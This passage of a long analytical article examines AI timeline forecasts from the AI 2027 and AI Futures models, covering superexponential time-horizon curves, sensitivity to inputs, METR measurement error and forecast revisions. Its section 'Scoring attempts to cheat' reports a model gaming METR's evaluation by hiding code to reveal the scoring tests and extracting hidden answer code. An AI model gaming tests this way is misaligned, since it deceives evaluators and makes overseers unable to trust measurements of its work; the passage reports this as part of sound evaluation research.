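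That robustness comes from the shrinking-doublings formula, not just from growth being superexponential. The log-quadratic curve from the earlier comparison has the same first two doublings but takes 14 months to get from the lower threshold to the higher one.

The wait is proportional to the doubling time under every curve shape. The next table, also in months, varies the threshold and the doubling time separately across Lifland's 80% intervals, holding the other at its central value.

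| Input and range | Wait with d = 1 | Wait with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, 1 month to 1,200 years | 42 to 104 | 28 to 41 |
| First doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months | 41 to 147 | 21 to 74 |

Uncertainty about the doubling time matters about four times as much as uncertainty about the threshold when d = 0.9, but less than twice as much on the exponential curve. Someone who expects strong acceleration would therefore improve their forecast more by measuring the current pace better than by defining the milestone better.

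A shorter doubling time can also have the same effect on the forecast date as a lower d. An exponential that doubles every 2.3 months reaches ten years of work after 37 months, just as the curve with d = 0.9 and a first doubling of 4.5 months does. The two curves give the same date only for that threshold. The exponential reaches 1.5 months of work after 23 months, while the accelerating curve reaches it after 29.

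### Sensitivity in the full models

The AI 2027 model and the AI Futures Model both add other causes of faster or slower progress, which change how much d matters.

In the AI 2027 model, research feedback made the choice of curve matter less. With Lifland's median values, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and in September 2028 on the exponential, a gap of 20 months compared with 36 in the first table. The AI research multiplier depended on the share of the required progress already made, so it followed the same path on every curve. The code then averaged the multiplier with 1, because AI did not speed up the growth in compute. Integrating this average over the whole path reduces every wait to about 52% of its original length.

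This factor nearly reproduces the published dates. Adding Lifland's four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough gives waits of 41 and 77 months without feedback. Feedback shortens these to 21 and 40 months, which puts the milestone in January 2027 or August 2028, counting from April 2025.

The same calculation shows why the error in the multiplier's path affected the curves differently. The formula Lifland intended gives a factor of 65% instead of 52%, which lengthens the wait by about five months on the accelerating curve and ten months on the exponential.

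d matters more in the AI Futures Model than in the simple formula. When the model came out, Kokotajlo switched his own forecast to a plain exponential and kept his other values the same, which moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to the recent pace of about four months cancelled most of that delay, giving 2030 even with the exponential. In a METR note on the measure's limitations, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors reports that changing d alone can move the forecast for the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that METR has little data on how superexponential future growth will be.

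The dates for superintelligence move just as far. The table shows two experiments that change only d in the version of the model published in December 2025.

| Other values | Lower d | Superintelligence | With d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website's defaults | 0.92 | July 2034 | After 2045 |
| A set chosen to give dates close to AI 2027's | 0.85 | December 2027 | November 2034 |

The model doesn't use the time horizon directly once coding is fully automated, so most of these delays must come from the wait for the automated coder. When one user set d to 1, the model forecast an automated coder in 2042.

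Much of this extra sensitivity arises because the model projects slower growth in compute and staff in later years. A curve that needs more effective compute therefore also accumulates it at a slower rate. Suppose that growth in effective compute halves after four years. In the first table, the curve with d = 0.92 reaches ten years of work after 42 months, before the slowdown begins, so its date stays the same. The exponential still has 25 months of progress to make at the four-year mark, and this now takes 51 months. It reaches ten years of work after 99 months instead of 73, and the gap between the two curves grows from just over 31 months to 57.

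In the table of superintelligence dates, the default set has the larger delay even though its d changes less, probably for the same reason. Even with d = 1, the AI 2027 set makes most of its progress while compute is still growing quickly, whereas the default set has much further to go when growth slows.

### Why the distribution of dates is skewed

A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs can run the model thousands of times, drawing new values for each run, and report the spread of dates. This spread usually has a short early tail and a long late one. Some of the asymmetry comes from d. When d ranges symmetrically from 0.95 to 1.05, the wait for the ten-year threshold ranges from 51 to 109 months, and the exponential's 73 months (d = 1) is much closer to the early end.

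Mixing separate curve shapes adds to the effect. This example uses Lifland's original weights for the shapes (45%, 45% and 10%), fixes the threshold at ten years and leaves out research feedback. The first doubling time varies lognormally around 4.5 months, with 80% of runs between about 2.4 and 8.5 months. The earliest tenth of runs finish within 25 months, half finish within 57, and the latest tenth take more than 146. The 10th percentile is therefore 32 months before the median, while the 90th is 89 months after it.

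| | d = 0.9 | d = 1 | d = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Median wait in months | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| Share of the earliest tenth | 94% | 6% | Almost none |
| Share of the latest tenth | 1% | 38% | 61% |

An exponential run can finish within 25 months only if its doubling time is about 1.5 months or less, which is rare. An accelerating run can do so with a doubling time of about three months, which is well inside the range. The early tail therefore consists almost entirely of accelerating runs, and someone who rejects superexponential growth should assign very little probability to those early dates. The slower-than-exponential curve supplies most of the late tail, although it has only a tenth of the weight.

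Changing the weights on the curves moves the median more than the 10th percentile. Giving the accelerating curve 90% of the weight and the exponential 10% lowers the median from 57 months to 39 and the 10th percentile from 25 months to 20.

The median of all the runs also differs from the result of a single run with every input at its median. In this mixture the median d is 1, so the single run takes 73 months, but half of all runs finish within 57. Similarly, in the AI 2027 model, the exponential with median values gave September 2028, but the median of the simulation was August 2027.

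The AI Futures Model draws d from one continuous range, and its dates are also skewed. The AI Futures Project told a reader that later dates spread the uncertainty over more years, partly because compute and staff grow more slowly as the forecast goes further out. With Lifland's December 2025 parameter values, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. After adjusting for factors outside the model, he gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085.

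Research also tends to accelerate more sharply in the simulations that reach a superhuman coder early. In 17% of all the model's simulations, research accelerates after full automation at least as sharply as it did with the AI 2027 model's median values, counting only improvements in research taste. The share is 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. This is partly because the forecasters correlated some inputs, so fast progress in coding usually goes with fast progress in research taste.

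### How the published medians moved

The project's dates have moved by years in both directions since April 2025. Some of these shifts came from changes to the model and others from new measurements of AI systems. The rows below use different milestones and statistics, so they do not form a single series.

| Revision | What it forecasts | Before | After | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections during 2025 | Superhuman coder, median of the time-horizon simulation with Lifland's values | August 2027 | November 2029 | Model |
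| December 2025 | Superhuman coder, single accelerating run with Lifland's median values | January 2027 | December 2031 | Model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's own median | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Data |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Lifland's own median | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Data |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | As in April | Slightly earlier | Both |

The 2025 corrections moved the median 27 months later. Fixing the research multiplier accounted for nine of those months. The rest came from fixing other problems that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, and from a few smaller improvements by the forecasters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, so an early date remained quite likely.

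The largest shift came with the December 2025 model, and little of it was due to new data. Lifland attributes about 0.6 years of the five-year gap between the two single runs to 80% horizons growing more slowly than his old values predicted. Nearly all the rest came from the model changes described earlier, so most of the shift does not reflect slower AI progress.

2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year, and their medians were later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Several newspapers compared 2027 with the new model's output for Lifland's median values and presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's actual median for an AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Part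 of Lifland's change came in July 2025, when he cited corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had been slowing programmers down.

In April 2026 the dates moved the other way, mostly because of new measurements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* adopted METR's new task suite, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened the median present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from three years of work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

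The simple formula suggests that Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time mattered more than his lower threshold. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour and d is 0.92. With the old doubling time and threshold, the wait is 45 months. Shortening the doubling time alone reduces it to 32 months, and lowering the threshold alone reduces it to 41. Both changes together reduce it to 30, a saving of about 15 months, which is close to the year and a half by which his median moved. Lifland's median moved about as far, although the update mentions no change to his threshold.

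The effects of method and data are harder to separate in the August 2026 revision. The AI Futures Project added the methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and removed an approximation that had made the automated coder arrive too early. It also began to simulate the training run that software improvements need before they take effect, which mainly slows progress after coding is automated. On the data side, it estimated that AI progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, up from about 65% in its earlier grading. That increase does not reflect data alone, because the project had also dropped some older predictions from the grading. Kokotajlo calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at a pace of 60%.

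The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government action to slow it. The forecasters had not been clear about this before, and some had already been making the assumption, so comparisons with their earlier medians are slightly uneven.

Each forecaster's own median includes a further adjustment by judgement. In January 2026 Lifland's median for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than his model's output, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and to understate shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when his median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The corrected time-horizon model later gave a date close to that. In August Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, thought his model results were too confident, so he lowered the probability of an automated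 coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

New data have not brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts much closer together. Their medians for the automated coder were a little over two years apart before the April update and about two years apart after it. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that the forecasts had not converged even though Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that the absolute gap had stayed about the same and called this "somewhat concerning". Both use the same METR results, so a faster measured trend moves both medians earlier but does little to resolve their disagreements about the other inputs.

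## How the forecast depends on the present time horizon

The present time horizon (H0) had surprisingly little effect on the AI 2027 model's dates. A Reddit user showed this by changing the starting 80% horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. No person can do anything in 15 nanoseconds, so an AI with that horizon would be useless. According to titotal, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder. Its median was 2035.

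### Why the most likely date stayed near 2026

The new start put the AI almost 36 doublings further from the threshold, but on the accelerating curve those doublings take very little time. The curve reaches every threshold before its singularity at T0/(1 − d), and the timing of that singularity doesn't depend on the starting horizon, H0. With d = 0.9, the singularity comes after ten times the first doubling time, which is 25 to 90 months for the doubling times in Lifland's 80% interval.

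Lowering the present time horizon, H0, adds doublings, and the formula puts them at the end of the curve, where doublings are shortest. With the model's central values and Lifland's threshold of ten years of work, the 36 extra doublings take eight months. Lowering H0 from four hours to 15 milliseconds, a factor of about a million, lengthens the time to reach the threshold by only 11 months.

On the exponential curve, each extra doubling takes 4.5 months, so the same change adds 13 years. The exponential runs moved the median. The next table uses the previous section's simplified mixture of 45% accelerating, 45% exponential and 10% slower runs, with entries in months.

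| Starting horizon | Most likely wait | Earliest tenth finish within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 34 | 25 | 57 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 35 | 31 | 132 |

Slightly less than half of the runs were accelerating, so the median fell among the fastest exponential runs, which now took years longer. If a large majority of runs had been accelerating, the median would hardly have moved. For example, with 90% of the weight on the accelerating curve and 10% on the exponential, starting at a nanosecond moves the median only from 39 months to 48. In the full model, AI's help brings all these dates forward, while a projected slowdown in compute and hiring from about 2029 pushes the later ones back.

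Lifland at first defended the result. He pointed out that the median had moved by eight years, and thought the expected slowdown was a good reason for the most likely date to stay in the 2020s. He later agreed that the model gave unreasonable results when the horizon started very low. He would have given sharp acceleration a much lower probability from such a start, so his settings made sense only for the horizon of early 2025.

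### Shifting the curve

In their longer reply, the forecasters argued that anyone who lowers H0 on an accelerating curve should also lengthen the present doubling time. Their arguments for acceleration depend on the horizon an AI has reached rather than on the date. An AI with a shorter horizon is at an earlier, slower part of the same curve, so the whole curve should shift later in time without changing shape.

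The rule follows from the definition of d. An AI that has gone from H0 to a horizon H has completed log2(H/H0) doublings, and each was d times as long as the one before. The doubling time at H is therefore

T(H) = T0 × d^(log2(H/H0))

With T0 = 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon and d = 0.9, the doubling time is 5 months at 7.5 minutes, 2.4 months at 16 hours and about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds. Every tenfold increase in the horizon shortens the doubling time by 30%.

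The next table starts from the same central values and gives the change in the time until the horizon reaches ten years of work. A minus sign means an earlier date.

| New starting horizon | Exponential | Accelerating, only H0 changed | Accelerating, curve shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 minutes | −15 months | −3.4 months | −13 months |
| 30 minutes | −4.5 months | −0.9 months | −4.5 months |
| 7.5 minutes | +4.5 months | +0.8 months | +5 months |
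| 1.5 minutes | +15 months | +2.4 months | +19 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | +13 years | +8 months | +159 years |

Halving H0 adds one doubling under every treatment. If only H0 changes, the extra doubling comes just before the threshold and takes 0.8 months. If the curve is shifted, the extra doubling comes at the start and takes T0/d, or 5 months. The delay from shifting the curve is the same for every threshold, but the delay from changing H0 alone shrinks as the threshold rises.

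The reply makes more sense when the change goes the other way. On this curve, an AI with a 100-year horizon has a doubling time of about 17 days. If someone forecasting from that point reset the horizon to 15 minutes but kept the 17-day doubling time, they would predict infinite horizons within six months. That is an obvious mistake, and the nanosecond test contains the same one.

### Whether the reply answers the criticism

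The reply explains how a user should change the inputs, but the published code did not make that change. It held the horizon at 15 minutes and drew the doubling time separately, so changing one did not adjust the other. The test therefore exposed a flaw in the simulation, but it is a weaker objection to accelerating curves in general. The shifted answer of 159 years isn't credible either, because it assumes that d stayed at 0.9 through 36 earlier doublings that nobody observed. The forecasters themselves found it unclear what a horizon of one millisecond would mean.

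For realistic errors, whether to shift the curve depends on why H0 is wrong, because forecasters estimate H0 and T0 from the same measurements. Suppose METR's contractors were slow, and every model's horizon is really half the published value. All the points on the chart then move down together, but the slope still implies a doubling time of 4.5 months, so changing only H0 fits the data better than lengthening the doubling time to five months. Lifland could still object that the speedup he expects at horizons of weeks or months would now be one doubling further away.

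ErnestScribbler finds that systematic errors in the human times could be large. An error as big as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3 but hardly change the doubling time. If the threshold came from the same kind of timing, it would shift too, so the forecast date would barely change.

If only the newest model's horizon is wrong, the slope of the trend changes too. Suppose that model has a measured horizon of 12 hours and a model from a year earlier had one of 1.5 hours, three doublings lower. The doubling time is then four months, and an exponential reaches a horizon of ten years of work in 43 months. If the newer model's horizon is really 20% lower, the lower start alone adds 1.3 months. But the year then contains only 2.7 doublings, which lengthens the doubling time to 4.5 months and makes the total delay 6.6 months. A trend fitted to many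 models would change less than this one, which uses only two.

The reply also implies an earlier date. A doubling time averaged over past models describes the middle of the period they cover, and on an accelerating curve the current doubling time is shorter. If the last four doublings took 4.5 months on average and d is 0.9, the next takes 3.4 months, and the horizon reaches ten years of work in 28 months instead of 37. A forecaster who ties the doubling time to the horizon therefore has to state the horizon at which the doubling time was 4.5 months.

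### How uncertain current horizons are

Lifland expected that using an interval for H0, the present time horizon, would have little effect on the AI 2027 results. He was right about the accelerating runs, because the code made them insensitive to H0. Exponential runs and shifted curves are much more sensitive to it, and the error bars on H0 have grown as models approached the limits of METR's tasks.

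The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon spans three and a half doublings, or 14 months of growth at four months per doubling. According to METR's note on the measure's limitations, it is unknown whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5, a difference of nearly four months of growth. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the same unusually easy or hard tasks affect them all. If Claude Mythos Preview's true horizon was 64 hours instead of METR's lower bound of 16, an exponential forecast from that model should be eight months earlier.

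In March 2026, METR examined how much its own choices affect the results, especially for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column of the table converts each effect into months of exponential growth with a four-month doubling time.

| Source of error or change in method | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way | 4 months either way |
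| A different curve for success rates | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 months later |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | 3 months later |
| Allowing for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower (0% to 60%) | 2 months later (0 to 5) |
| Counting no task as longer than eight hours | 10% to 15% lower | Under 1 month later |
| Correcting the fitting mistake | Up to 20% lower | Up to 1.3 months later |

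The fitting mistake was a penalty on steep success curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the strongest models' 50% horizons but generally raised 80% horizons, so forecasts based on 50% horizons should have moved in the opposite direction from those based on 80% horizons.

Noise in the human times matters most for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. This bias could matter more with the much longer tasks in METR's November suite.

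#### Scoring attempts to cheat

Uncertainty about a single model can be larger than all of these effects, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

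METR measured a 50% horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored these attempts. The next table gives the number of months until the horizon reaches ten years of work, starting from each value. The doubling time is four months, and the accelerating curve has d = 0.9. The shifted curve has a doubling time of four months when the horizon is 71 hours.

| Present horizon | Exponential | Accelerating, only H0 changed | Accelerating, curve shifted |
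|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | 43 | 27 | 36 |
| 71 hours | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| 270 hours | 25 | 19 | 16 |

The choice of scoring rule moves the forecast date by eight months if the forecaster changes only H0, but by 18 to 20 months on the exponential and the shifted curve. Counting cheating as success credits a model with work it did not do, while counting it as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Failure seems the better default for forecasting useful coding work, because a company can't use a program that passes its tests only by cheating. METR adds that the prompts in its test software may affect how often a model cheats, so part of the result may not reflect the model's ability.

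#### Horizons on real research tasks

The present horizon also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two success rates, with each rate placed at the middle of its time range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

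The October figure is about a seventh of METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that would delay an exponential forecast by nearly a year at four months per doubling. The same two figures imply a doubling time of about five months, which is somewhat slower growth than METR's recent trend. This is a rough calculation from two ranges of task length. The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

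### The dispute over 80% horizons

The AI 2027 model and its successor use 80% horizons, and analysts' estimates of these differ by more than a factor of ten. The Bayesian reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* defines the horizon in two ways. The *typical* horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is defined the same way, but for a task picked at random from those of that length.

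The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task of average difficulty, a 95% chance for an easy one and a 45% chance for a hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, its overall success rate on two-hour tasks is only 73%, so its 80% marginal horizon is below two hours. At a 50% threshold, the gains and losses cancel, and the two definitions agree.

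| Model | Typical | METR's published value | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 110 minutes | 42 minutes | About 5 minutes |

The reanalysis first concluded that METR reports something like the typical horizon and so overstates what models can do by about a factor of ten. A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal one, because it fits the success curve to every task of a given length, easy or hard. The reanalysis author accepted that the original description was wrong.

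A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition is right, but had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. The likely reason is that the reanalysis treats all recorded human times as exact. If METR guessed that a task takes an hour when it takes four, it appears in the reanalysis as an unusually hard one-hour task. Such errors exaggerate how much difficulty varies, which lowers the marginal horizon. The factor of ten is therefore probably too large, although nobody has yet settled the correct value.

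The 80% horizon is also fragile because METR fits each model's results with a two-parameter logistic curve, which can't fit short and long tasks separately. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve its record. This happened because the few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. A version of the method with the same steepness for every model predicted held-out results best, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is noise.

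The dispute has a modest effect on dates. Its author says that using marginal instead of typical horizons changes forecasts by no more than about a year, but the published dates show a longer delay for exponential growth:

| Ability over time | Delay for one month of work | Delay for 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | 20 months | 20 months |
| Power law | 14 months | 12 months |
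| Quadratic | 11 months | 10 months |

The delay on the straight line matches the date formula. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon is 26 times the marginal one, or 4.7 doublings, which take 20 months at the fitted pace of 4.3 months each. The delay is shorter on the accelerating curves, and it shrinks as the threshold rises, because the extra doublings come at the end, when doublings are fastest. Adding them at the end is right here because the new definition lowers every model's horizon without changing the measured pace. However, a forecaster who adopts the marginal definition should also reconsider the threshold, because 80% success on randomly chosen tasks is a stricter requirement.

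### Updating on a new measurement

When a new model's horizon is higher than expected, the measurement may be too high, the earlier horizon estimate may have been too low, the pace may be faster than the forecaster thought, or growth may be accelerating. How much to revise H0, T0 and d depends on how uncertain each was before the result.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, mainly revised his estimate of the pace of progress. He had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the task suite then in use, as tdo noted. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

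Suppose a forecaster expects a new model to have a 16-hour horizon six months after the last measurement, based on an exponential trend with a four-month doubling time. METR measures 32 hours, one doubling more. Each measurement has a standard error of half a doubling, and uncertainty about the pace adds a standard error of 0.3 doublings over the six months. If these errors are independent and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, each source's expected share of the extra doubling equals its share of the total variance. That is about 42% each for the errors in the new and old measurements, and 15% for the pace.

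| How the forecaster explains the surprise | Present horizon | Doubling time | Months to ten years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 16 hours | 4 months | 41 |
| The old horizon was too low | 32 hours | 4 months | 37 |
| The pace is faster | 32 hours | 2.4 months | 22 |
| Divides it by variance | 24 hours | 3.6 months | 35 |

The forecast date moves 19 months earlier if the forecaster attributes the whole surprise to the pace, and six months earlier if they split it according to variance. But if models share most of the measurement error, that shared error cancels when the forecaster compares them, so more of the surprise should be attributed to the pace.

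A single result provides almost no direct evidence about d. With a first doubling of four months, lowering d from 1 to 0.85 raises the predicted horizon after six months by only 5%, far less than the measurement error. After two years, even d = 0.92 gives a horizon 3.6 times as long as the exponential does. Lifland nonetheless became slightly more confident in acceleration soon after AI 2027 came out, because o3 and o4-mini were above the exponential trend.

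New results can still change d indirectly, because the curve also has to fit old models. To match GPT-3's horizon, d must be about 0.93 if the doubling time in early 2025 was 4.5 months, and about 0.91 if it was four months. Shortening the doubling time to four months while leaving d at 0.93 reduces the forecast time to reach a horizon of ten years of work from 45 months to 40. Lowering d to 0.91 as well reduces it to 35 months, but this is justified only if one smooth curve describes the whole period, with no break in 2024.
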